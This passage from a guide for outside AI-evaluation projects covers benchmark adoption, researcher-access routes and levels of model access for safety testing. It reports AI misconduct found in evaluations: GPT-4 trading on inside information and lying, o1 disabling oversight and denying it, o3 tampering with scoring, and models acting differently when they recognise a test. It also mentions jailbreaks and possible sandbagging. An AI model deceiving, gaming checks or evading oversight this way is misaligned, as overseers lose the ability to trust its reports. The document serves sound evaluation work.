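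xAI also says in the Grok 4.6 card that the model's dual-use knowledge is below the safety thresholds in its framework. The public framework contains no numerical thresholds for such knowledge, and the model's VCT score is three times the experts' score. xAI may have internal thresholds, but readers cannot check the claim.

A developer can reasonably leave benchmark names out of a framework, since tests go out of date, the MASK limit was weak, and a company can update a model card more quickly than a policy. But a short note could have explained the decision. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some developers weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell this from legitimate revision without a log of changes. A mention in a framework is valuable to outside projects but may not last, so they should save each version and ask the developer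 about any change that removes their test.

### SWE-bench Verified and changing test conditions

SWE-bench gives a model a reported fault in a real software project and uses hidden tests to check whether its fix works. University researchers created the original. In 2024 OpenAI worked with them to select 500 tasks that people had checked for SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon used this version in most major launches, but rarely ran it under the same conditions.

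In May 2026, the LessWrong post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* compared the test conditions developers had reported. Its author had also written OpenAI's account of the benchmark's flaws.

| Developer and models | Tasks used | Reported conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 to Opus 4.5 | 500 | No planning tool, reasoning off; five trials for Opus 4.5 |
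| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | Apparently 500 | Reasoning on, 25 trials |
| Anthropic, Mythos and Opus 4.7 | Apparently 500 | Maximum reasoning, five trials |
| OpenAI, o3-mini onwards | 477 | Four trials for o3-mini |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line, file tool and submit tool, ten trials |

OpenAI's system card for o3-mini confirms the figure of 477 and explains that these were the tasks the company had validated on its own infrastructure. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists another version, a "hard subset" of SWE-bench Verified, among the tests of AI research ability. The post does not mention this version. Independent testers have similar problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484 tasks, and Epoch significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026.

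Some of these differences matter more than others. Running 25 trials instead of five makes the average less noisy but should not raise or lower it systematically. Leaving out tasks can shift the score by a few points. If a model solves 80% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 would be between about 76% and 81%, depending on how it did on the missing 23. Turning on reasoning or adding tools can matter much more, because it changes what the model can do. A project should therefore insist most firmly that developers disclose tools and reasoning settings.

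Developers often make these changes for mundane reasons. The post describes the weeks before a launch as chaotic. In its example, an infrastructure failure ruins three of ten trials, and staff report the remaining results instead of delaying the release. A project can plan for this by publishing a smaller official version of its benchmark, with its own human baseline, for developers who cannot run the full one.

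SWE-bench's tests also passed many fixes that the software projects' maintainers would have rejected. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked maintainers to review fixes for 95 tasks without knowing whether a person or one of five AI models had written them.

OpenAI eventually abandoned SWE-bench Verified because of flawed tasks and contamination. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents and a researcher then reviewed the flagged tasks more closely and confirmed 200 of them as broken, while experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was unusable.

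The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% were broken, these models must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones, even if they solved every sound one. Some of the broken tasks had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. OpenAI published its method and reasons, which gives the next benchmark builder a list of faults to avoid. xAI gave the builders of VCT, WMDP, Cybench and MASK no similar information when it silently removed their benchmarks.

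*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside organisations run the benchmarks in system cards under standard conditions. Its author doubts that companies have much incentive to agree, but some already use outside testers when good scores help sell a product. Most of xAI's coding and office-work results for Grok 4.6 came from outside organisations such as Cognition, Mercor and Artificial Analysis. xAI credited no outside tester for its main biology results, including VCT, although it gave outsiders an unrestricted version of the model for cyber testing. Outside testing is therefore feasible on a launch schedule, and a safety project can cite these arrangements when a developer says otherwise.

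### KORA and child safety

KORA, a much smaller project than METR or SecureBio, tests how chatbots treat children. One AI model plays the child and another grades the conversation. More than 15 child-safety experts, psychologists and researchers helped build the benchmark, which is free to download. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports results for models from nine providers in 25 risk categories, including emotional dependence and help with cheating on homework. The median score was 75% for Anthropic's models, 55% for OpenAI's and 13% for Mistral's.

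KORA found that models scored 26 points higher on average when testers told them the child's age, which would be an easy change for developers to make. Outside projects rarely have a result that a product team could act on so easily. But the models could also have been responding to the hint that someone was testing child safety, so developers would need to check the effect with real users.

No frontier developer has publicly said that it uses KORA. Herlin asked AI companies to share anonymised data on how children use their products, but KORA has not reported that any company agreed. KORA's later post, *We evaluated the AI apps kids use*, still complained that nobody outside the companies could see what their apps say to children. The companies have not explained their silence. They may be worried about privacy or bad publicity, or may already test for these risks in private.

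xAI, at least, had its own test. It reported that Grok 4.6 complied with 0.00% of requests in an internal test of the most severe child-safety category. A model can refuse all such requests and still do a child's homework or encourage the child to treat it as a friend. A perfect internal score may therefore make a developer less interested in an outside test that covers different risks under the same name.

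KORA had more success with companies that build apps on other developers' models. Herlin's *How Product Builders are Using KORA to Make Their Apps Safer* reports that MyDD.ai scored 88.3% overall but only 61.9% on risks to children's development, which its chief executive called a blind spot. Pebble changed its model provider partly because of its results. Skolon is adding the scores to its app for users to see when they choose a model. These accounts come from KORA and its users, so they probably leave out companies that tried the benchmark and found it unhelpful.

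Other projects have also adopted KORA's software. *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing* describes how the start-up apgard ai used it to build a test of young people's mental wellbeing, with support from the Safe Online fund. For a small project, app makers can be a better first audience than frontier developers. App makers often lack their own testers and can decide quickly, and a frontier developer may listen more to a customer who leaves over a safety score than to the benchmark's creators.

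### What the successes share

The safety benchmarks that appeared in system cards tested risks that developers already had to assess, mainly biological weapons and cyberattacks. Most of them also reached developers through an existing relationship. VCT was connected to developers through their industry body, an xAI adviser had helped write three of the benchmarks xAI used, and METR had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023. KORA was easy to run and gave clear results, but it didn't test a risk that developers already had to assess, and it had no existing relationship with them.

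VCT remained in use partly because it was hard, while Cybench stopped being informative once models solved all its tasks. But difficulty alone does not make a benchmark influential. The clearest signs of influence on models or safety limits came from SecureBio's work with particular developers. Only METR kept full control of how its test was run, because it ran the test itself.

These cases are a biased sample because they are drawn from benchmarks that left a public record. A test that a developer rejected by email or used in secret leaves almost none. The cases also overlap, since CAIS helped build three of the six safety benchmarks and nearly all the evidence about numerical limits comes from xAI, whose practice may be unusual.

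KORA is a weak basis for comparison because it differs from VCT in subject, age and connections at once. It launched in 2026, so developers have had little time to adopt it. A better study would check which of all the safety benchmarks released in a given year appeared in system cards over the next two years. Without such a study, good connections and a subject that developers already test seem the most plausible explanations for uptake, but many unadopted benchmarks may have had both.

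## Routes from first contact to a working relationship

A project that has no relationship with a developer can build one in stages, starting with work that needs no permission. The table lists six routes, from the least commitment to the most. Only the researcher-access programmes have published timetables, so the waits listed for the other routes are estimates, based largely on how long Apollo Research took.

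| Route | What a project needs | Likely wait | What it gains | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing public models | An account and money for usage | None | A result it can show people | The company suspends the account or ignores the result |
| Researcher-access programme | A safety research proposal | Up to a month or so at Anthropic, one to five months at OpenAI | About $1,000 of credits | The company never replies |
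| Shared harness | Working, documented code | Days or weeks | A test that developers can run easily | Nobody at a developer runs it |
| Government institute | A skill the institute lacks | Several months | Income, a reference and indirect access to unreleased models | Staff or priorities change |
| Joint paper | A company researcher who wants the answer | Six months to a year | Internal data and colleagues who know the project | The researcher moves on |
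| Pre-release tests | A track record, good security and staff free at short notice | A year or more | An early model and a place in the system card | The time is too short to reach a conclusion |

### Testing public models without permission

A developer has no say over what paying customers publish about a released model. But safety tests often require asking for things that the developer's usage policy forbids. For example, a project has to ask a model about poisons to test whether it helps people make them.

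A company may respond to an outside researcher's work by suspending their account. The speaker in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said this had happened at many companies. Researchers without contacts at the leading developers especially feared this.

In the United States, some tests also carry a legal risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. The Copyright Office has not granted AI researchers an exemption from section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that some techniques may still break either law, and that section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for research on anything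 other than security. A project that only sends questions through its own account probably breaks neither law, though it may breach the company's terms. A project that plans to extract hidden data or bypass access controls should see a lawyer first.

A *safe harbour*, a company's promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts, would reduce both risks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes that the promise hold even when the findings expose the company to criticism. In return, researchers would have to protect people's privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business. The same researchers' *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research*, published by Stanford HAI, examined the policies of seven leading developers and concluded that these often discouraged good-faith research.

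The best argument for a safe harbour is that without one, companies choose who may study them. The main difficulty is telling researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers. Rules of conduct help a company judge people only after they have acted, so it would probably still want some way to check them before they start.

In January 2026 the security company HackerOne launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which gives companies and researchers a shared standard for authorised testing (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). It extends a framework for ordinary security research that HackerOne introduced in 2022 and describes as widely adopted (SecurityBrief UK, *HackerOne launches safe harbour to protect AI testers*, 2026). The safe harbor can protect researchers only from companies that adopt it, so a project should check whether the developer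 whose systems it wants to test has done so.

A bug bounty may be a simpler route for attacks on a model's safeguards, because the company invites the attack. Anthropic runs one for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to ignore its safety training. OpenAI launched one in April 2026 for jailbreaks that defeat its biology safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

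### Researcher-access and grant programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic both give safety researchers free credits for their public models. OpenAI's programme was open in August 2026 and Anthropic's in May 2026, so applicants should check that they are still accepting applications before relying on either.

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in credits and reviews applications in March, June, September and December. Applicants must be affiliated with a university or another research organisation, or be a nonprofit that does research. Credits arrive four to six weeks after the review, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. A project that applies in early December 2026 could have them by February, but one applying in January would probably wait until late April or May.

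Anthropic reviews applications to its External Researcher Access Program on the first Monday of each month, so the next dates are 7 December 2026 and 4 January 2027. It usually awards $1,000. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, the company receives thousands of applications a month and does not write to people it turns down, so applicants who hear nothing after a review have been rejected.

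At $10 per million tokens, a $1,000 grant would pay for ten runs of a test with 400 short questions, but only ten attempts at a single hacking task that used 10 million tokens per attempt.

Neither programme includes unreleased models or an exemption from the usage policy. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for a small number of testing partners. It will consider an exemption if the researcher already works closely with an Anthropic employee, who has to start the approval process. OpenAI offers only an appeal, for researchers who think it suspended them by mistake. A relationship with one employee is much more useful than the credits, and a project that can afford its own usage shouldn't delay its work for a grant.

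Individuals can also apply to work with Anthropic's researchers through its fellowship. Signpost News' *Applications Open for Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* reports that the programme accepted people with permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and valued ability over credentials. A fellow may return with useful contacts, but a team of three would be without a third of its staff during the fellowship.

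### Shared harnesses and government institutes

Contributing to a shared harness mainly saves the developer work. Apollo Research replaced its own software with Inspect partly because moving its tests into partners' systems had been "quite painful" (*Apollo Is Adopting Inspect*, 2024). Listing a test in the Inspect Evals register avoids much of that trouble but does not put its author in touch with anyone. The author can make a conversation more likely by giving a contact address and answering bug reports quickly, since a bug report from a developer's engineer is an easy way to start one.

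Government institutes can bring a project closer to model access. In November 2024, the British institute, UK AISI, announced a bounty for new evaluations. By the end of that year, it had also published results from pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it ran jointly with its American counterpart. If an institute uses a project's test in this way, the test can be run on an unreleased model without the project having its own agreement with the developer. The bounty is now two years old, so a project should ask the institute which evaluations it currently lacks.

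In the United States, a project can also try to join a consortium. In 2024, Apollo belonged to the one run by the American institute, and OpenAI is in the AI consortium led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI. Membership does not give a project access to models, but it may put a small project in the same meetings as a developer's staff.

Institutes depend on governments, whose plans can change. In April 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly dropped its choice for director of CAISI during his onboarding and picked someone else. A change like that could easily delay a small partner's work by months.

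Institutes also cannot always get what they need from developers. Testers at the British institute took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but Transformer reported that the institute could not verify the final safeguards before launch. A project that works through an institute will probably have even less influence over timing, and confidentiality rules may stop it from learning the results of its own test.

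### Joint papers and pre-release tests

For a joint paper, a project needs an employee who is interested in the question and has time to work on it. The employee can get data and permissions that an outsider cannot, such as the usage-policy exemption at Anthropic. The paper also lets the company see how the project works before trusting it with a release, which is useful because developers find it hard to judge outsiders. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Lama Ahmad, then OpenAI's red-teaming lead, said at a 2024 workshop that there was no clear framework showing which evaluators were trustworthy and in which areas.

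Joint papers are fragile because they usually depend on one or two people, who may change teams or leave. Co-authoring a paper also makes the project a less convincing judge of the same work later. A group that helped develop a safety technique should tell readers about its role if it later assesses a model trained with that technique.

Pre-release tests require a contract, secure systems and staff who can start almost immediately, and they can still produce little evidence. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, it mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* concludes that, given this awareness and the short window, the low rates are not substantial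 evidence about the model's alignment either way. Apollo also declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, although it had received a checkpoint. Other projects should be as willing as Apollo to report that they could not reach a conclusion.

### Apollo Research from 2023 to 2026

Apollo, which started in May 2023, used nearly all of these routes, and its own reports make it the best-documented example. For its first well-known result, it put GPT-4 under different degrees of pressure to see whether the model would break the law. GPT-4 consistently traded on inside information and then lied about it, even when asked directly. Apollo presented this result to leaders from governments, civil society and AI companies at Britain's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023 (Apollo Research, *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The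 experiment does not seem to have needed special access.

By May 2024, the British institute had hired Apollo to build tests for deception. Apollo had also red-teamed OpenAI's fine-tuning service before its launch, with OpenAI's agreement, and advised a developer on the deception part of its safety framework. Apollo Research (2024) documents this work but not how it began. The summit probably helped Apollo get the British contract, since the same government hosted the summit and founded the institute. Its role in the OpenAI work is less clear, because that work could have started before the summit.

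The next step was fairly safe for OpenAI. Apollo's first assessment in an OpenAI system card was of GPT-4o, and according to *GPT-4o System Card*, it took place after the company had released the model's text version. Apollo used 14 tasks on scheming, self-awareness and reasoning about others' beliefs. In 2025 it reported that its tests for precursors of scheming had limited power to predict how models did on its later scheming tests. The GPT-4o tasks appear to have been tests for precursors. If so, they helped Apollo's relationship with OpenAI more than they helped anyone predict scheming.

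Apollo then tested o1 before its release in December 2024. It found that the model could scheme in basic ways when its goals conflicted with those of its developers, for example by trying to switch off oversight and then denying it. OpenAI summarised the results in its system card, and Apollo published a longer paper. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports wide press coverage, expanded partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and new ones with Amazon and Microsoft. OpenAI had let Apollo publish an unflattering result and kept working with it, which probably reassured both sides.

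The o1 tests also provided situations in which a model schemed often enough to measure. Researchers need such situations to tell whether a new training method reduces scheming. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a joint study of one such method, deliberative alignment, which significantly reduced scheming in controlled tests but did not eliminate it. The results were harder to interpret because the models were getting better at recognising tests. The o1 work probably led to this study, but that is an inference from their overlap in subject.

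Through the joint research, Apollo moved from testing finished models to studying how training changes them. Another study, from July 2026, found that OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, increased the model's tendency to seek reward. In November 2026, Apollo announced that it would place six people inside OpenAI for four months, and wrote that the pilot built on these studies. This is the only link between stages that Apollo itself documents. Leaders of frontier developers had also publicly promised access for embedded evaluators that September, so Apollo's record was not the only cause.

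Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of an assignment even after three years of joint work. In early December, Apollo's head of research said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

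Most projects could not copy this path exactly. Apollo grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, and by May 2024 it had seven philanthropic funding sources. It still lost potential recruits to industry, and its leaders spent far more time on fundraising than they expected. The o1 results were published about 18 months after Apollo's founding. Apollo also had an unusual platform at the summit, and groups that tried something similar and failed have left little record. A project with six months of funding should probably aim for a joint paper or work with an institute rather than a pre-release contract.

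Apollo kept its interpretability research (the study of models' internal workings) private for its first six months because it feared the work would help developers build more capable models. It later judged that losing outside feedback had done more harm than it expected. It also regretted waiting about nine months to appoint official advisers. A new project can easily avoid this second mistake by asking two or three respected researchers to review its plans every month or two.

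### Making the first approach

The advice below is mostly inference from these cases and from developers' published rules. The first step is to run the test on public models, including the developer's latest one, and find a result its staff would want to check. Apollo had such a result before it had any known agreement with a developer.

The best person to contact is usually a researcher who works on the same risk, because they can judge the result and recommend it to whoever manages outside testing. System cards and company papers often name these researchers, and an adviser or former colleague may be able to introduce the project. A general address or access form is a poor substitute, given how many applications Anthropic receives. Writing to one person at a time is better, because colleagues who receive the same email may each leave it to the others to reply.

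The proposal should fit on one page and contain:

- the decision that the result could inform, in the words of the developer's own safety framework if possible
- the result on public models, with its margin of error and a link to two or three transcripts
- the model, data and number of staff hours the project needs
- who would do the work, and how they would protect confidential material
- what the project wants to publish, and when the developer would see a draft
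- a start date, an end date and what each side would receive at the end

A project should bring up publication at this stage, even though the contract will settle the details. If the developer cannot accept any publication, finding out early saves both sides time.

A first pilot should answer one question. Transluce agreed to spend six weeks studying how well the internal tests OpenAI runs after training capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. That is a good model for scope, but Transluce's staff work on site, and a newcomer should ask for less. A virology group, for example, could offer to run 100 unpublished questions on one internal model within two weeks, with an hour-long call at the start and end. A test that small gives only a rough score, but that is enough to decide whether a larger test is worthwhile.

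The project can also offer to show the developer its findings before publishing them. In its assessment of four developers in early 2026, METR wrote each company a private report, let the companies approve which non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote the public version. This lets the developer's staff correct errors without controlling the conclusions.

Timing a proposal is harder than it used to be. The OpenAI system cards on Apollo's list from December 2025 to September 2026 are four to eleven weeks apart, so a proposal sent a month after one launch may arrive the week before another. The best time to write is probably one or two weeks after a release, when staff have finished the system card and know which tests gave them trouble. The proposal should concern a later model or no particular release. METR designed its early-2026 exercise to repeat periodically instead of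 following launches, which also makes it easier to schedule.

If nobody replies within two weeks, the project can send one short reminder and then try someone else. If there is still no reply, it should give the company a reasonable period to respond to any serious flaw and then publish its findings about the public models, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Publishing also gives the project something new to send the next time it writes. There is no settled procedure for disclosing flaws. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop that researchers often do not know whom to notify when a flaw affects several companies' products.

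## Negotiating access to models and information

When a project asks a developer for access, it is asking for the model, information about the model, and time to test it. A developer may be generous with one of these but not the others. For example, OpenAI let Apollo read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning but gave Apollo only three days with the model.

### The model, the information and the time

Evaluators usually distinguish three depths of access to a model:

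- **Black-box** access lets them send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, but not look inside the model.
- **Grey-box** access adds a partial view of the internals, or limited ways to change the model, such as fine-tuning it on their own data.
- **White-box** access opens the whole model, which can include its *weights*, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds.

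Even black-box access can vary widely in what it gives an outside tester. The public version of a model usually has safety training and *classifiers*, which are separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. A developer can switch off the classifiers for the tester, provide a helpful-only version, show the full reasoning instead of a summary, or supply several checkpoints. Having a version that does not refuse matters most when testing for dangerous knowledge.

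Grey-box access can include *log-probabilities*, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. White-box access adds full use of *activations*, which are the values inside the network while it processes a text, and *gradients*, which show how changing each weight would change the output. Evaluators can search activations for signs that a model recognises a test even when its output doesn't mention it.

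Useful information falls into four groups: the training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. The developer can share each in more or less detail. A signed statement is the easiest form to provide. In one assessment, OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement reveals no secrets, but it is only useful if it lists the internal tests it covers.

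Outside evaluators often get much less time than they need. The European Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In so little time, they can hardly use detailed documents or fine-tuning, even if the developer offers them. Access to log-probabilities can make up for some of the lost time, because evaluators need fewer repeated attempts to see how the model tends to answer. But no kind of access fully replaces another. For example, evaluators with only black-box access will struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), however many documents they read.

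### Access levels AL1 to AL3

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* defines three levels of access to the model, information and time. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, reasoning, and classifiers on or off | Instructions and tools given to the model, topics in the training data, summary of internal tests, how safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
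| AL2 | Grey-box, with fine-tuning, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box, with activations, gradients and direct access to classifiers | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the results |

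The paper presents AL1 as the minimum for frontier models, but a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls well short of it. It calls AL2 "clearly within reach", on the grounds that AL2 is unlikely to create significant security risks and that existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle the remaining risks. According to the paper, no outside evaluator was known to have tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. The levels predate the employee-like access that METR began to receive at Anthropic in autumn 2026.

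The labels are not yet standard. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but puts the model's raw reasoning at AL2 instead of AL1. A project that asks for "AL1" could therefore get a model whose reasoning it cannot read. A request that lists each item instead of using a label is safer.

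### A biology test at each level

Suppose a virology group has 100 unpublished multiple-choice questions about failed laboratory procedures, and specialists average 40% on them. The group wants to know whether an unreleased model does as well. The numbers in this example are invented.

An ordinary version of the model scores 20% but refuses to answer 30 of the questions. The group might conclude that the model knows little virology, when the score may be low only because its safety training makes it refuse.

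**AL1.** The group switches to a helpful-only version with the classifiers off, and the score rises to 32%. The reasoning shows no sign that the model is holding back. With a margin of error of about 9 points, the group might report that the model is probably weaker than specialists. This could be wrong, because better instructions or further training might bring out more ability, and the model could be underperforming without saying so in its reasoning. The score could also be too high if the model memorised some answers.

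**AL2.** The group fine-tunes the model on a few hundred similar questions and tests it again on the original 100. It now scores 46%, so the earlier conclusion understated what someone able to fine-tune the model could achieve. Log-probabilities also show how close the model came to each correct answer, but they do not remove the uncertainty from having only 100 questions. Fine-tuning may have taught the model the skill instead of revealing it, in which case 46% overstates what an ordinary customer could get. The model may also still have memorised some answers.

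**AL3.** The developer helps the group search the training data, and they find that 12 of the questions closely match published procedures. The model had answered 11 of those correctly. Without the 12 questions, it scores 35 out of 88, or 40%, and the group has to recalculate the specialists' average for the same 88 questions. The group can also check the model's activations for signs that it recognised the test. The remaining errors are harder to remove. The search may have missed a source, the method for reading activations may be unreliable, and even an accurate score on written questions would not show whether a beginner could do the laboratory work.

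In this example, the final estimate is lower than the AL2 estimate. A project can point this out to a developer who expects deeper access to produce only less favorable findings.

### What the results can assure

The AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how much confidence readers can have in an audit's conclusions, whereas access levels describe what evaluators receive. Confidence depends partly on access, but also on how much of the company the auditors examined and how much they had to rely on company claims they could not verify.

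| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, black-box, some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and actual practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, grey-box, records and interviews | Careless practice and selective reporting | Problems in systems the auditors did not sample | $1 million or more |
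| AAL-3, high | Several years, white-box, continuous monitoring | Most concealment and large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are very uncertain. As of January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. Its proponents recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

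A project can rank high on one scale and low on the other. A team with full white-box access to one model for three weeks could learn a great deal about that model but little about the company's other models or whether its staff follow their own rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "portfolio blindness" for one resulting mistake, in which auditors examine the best-behaved system and readers assume the rest are similar.

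Few small projects could pay for even AAL-1 on their own. They can contribute one test to a larger audit, or report a narrow result, such as "in ten days, using a helpful-only version, we found no evidence that the model outperforms specialists on these questions." The number of days and the model version should appear in the same sentence as the finding, because readers will often quote only that sentence.

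### METR's 15 days with o3

METR's assessment of o3 in April 2025 illustrates what a short test can and cannot establish. According to OpenAI, METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and the smaller o4-mini for 15 days. OpenAI also shared some of its internal results with METR and helped METR interpret its own findings.

METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, longer than that of any other public model. It also found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of attempts. In one task, which was to speed up a computation, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs (21%). With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 9% to 40%.

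More time would have allowed more runs and a closer look at why the model cheated on some tasks and not others. *Expanding External Access* cites METR's experience with o3 to argue that teams with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt existing ones, build their own harness or repeat failed runs. They must use the tests they already have, which may not suit a model that behaves in a new way.

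Other limits had little to do with time. METR saw nothing in o3's outputs to suggest deliberate underperformance, but it warned that outputs might not reveal it. According to OpenAI's summary, reliable detection would probably require analysis of the model's internal reasoning. METR also thought that testing a model only after training provides limited assurance. It did not consider o3 a significant catastrophic risk, but another month with the same access would not have resolved these doubts. A project should therefore tell the developer which doubts it could resolve with more time and which would require a different kind of access.

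Test results from a checkpoint may not hold for the final model. The Decoder reported that a former technical employee had called testing checkpoints a bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Outsiders cannot check this claim without access to both versions. A project that receives a checkpoint should ask the developer to repeat part of the test on the final model and report any large difference.

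### Apollo's case for white-box access

By 2026, some evaluators could read models' reasoning. But Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argued that this was no longer enough for tests of deception, since a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may not write down its suspicion in its reasoning.

The clearest evidence comes from Apollo's joint research with OpenAI, where o3's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed its reasoning about being in a test. In a separate comparison, inserting such reasoning reduced the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test without mentioning it 6.5% of the time and mentioned it only 0.8% of the time.

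Apollo wants evaluators to have, at a minimum:

- the full reasoning
- fine-tuning
- versions of the model with fewer safeguards
- all relevant tools
- activations

It adds that if a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Evaluators should also get whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators do not need it or that an alternative works equally well.

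The o3 experiment is strong evidence that awareness of a test changes behaviour, but weaker evidence for the value of white-box access. The researchers had to edit the model's written reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not allow, but they did not need its activations or weights. The best evidence that access to activations is useful comes from Anthropic's staff, who had their own tools and knew the model well. An outside team with a week might learn much less from the same data. Apollo specialises in tests for deception, so it has an interest in getting deeper access.

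The case for access to activations is convincing for tests of deception or restraint, where a model that recognises the test can spoil the result. It is less convincing for a test of virology knowledge, where a project will usually gain more from a helpful-only model, fine-tuning and another two weeks than from activations it has no experience in reading. Both kinds of project can benefit from requesting the same access as the company's own testers. A small team can ask what those testers used for the same risk and request that, without having to justify each technical item.

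### What developers risk

The worst outcome for a developer is that someone steals the weights, since a thief could run the model without safeguards. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Most outside tests avoid this risk because the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Trade secrets can also leak through a model's outputs. Researchers have shown that log-probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, and anyone with enough outputs can train a copy of the model on them. An evaluator's stolen password could also expose customer data. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used the tokens to take large amounts of customer data. Most capability tests do not need customer data, so a project should say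 in writing that it does not want any.

Safeguards against these risks take engineering time. Someone has to create accounts, prepare a separate version of the model, monitor its use and answer questions. This work often comes just before a launch, when the few people who know how to do it are usually busy. It helps to have a single contact person on each side and to start from an existing standard, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, instead of negotiating every term.

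Hurel and colleagues rated how much each type of access adds to each of these risks, drawing on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in total. They rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall, and asking a model ordinary questions and seeing evaluation results as the least. However, they considered ordinary questions high risk for one purpose, finding ways around a model's safety training. They call these expert judgements indicative. Google supported the project, which may have made it more attentive to developers' concerns, but evaluators also took part.

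They then matched the risks with safeguards, including these:

| Risk | What the developer can do | What both sides can agree |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Keep the weights in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that outsiders cannot copy from | Staff screening, activity logs, secure storage and deletion of transcripts |
| Copying through outputs | Limit the interface to what the test needs | No collection of outputs to train another model |
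| Stolen passwords | Require hardware security keys | Security training, a check of the evaluator's security, prompt notice of a breach |
| Access that outlasts the test | Make accounts expire automatically | A closing checklist and a fixed end date |
| Discovery of a dangerous ability | Give more sensitive access only to vetted evaluators | A deadline for telling the developer, and legal protection for good-faith research |

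Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for all the technical controls and treat most of the others as a shared responsibility. This helps small teams, which need careful procedures more than expensive equipment. Before first requesting access, a team should have hardware keys for every member, separate encrypted storage for the developer's material, a list of who can open it, and a date for deleting it. Setting this up takes perhaps a week.

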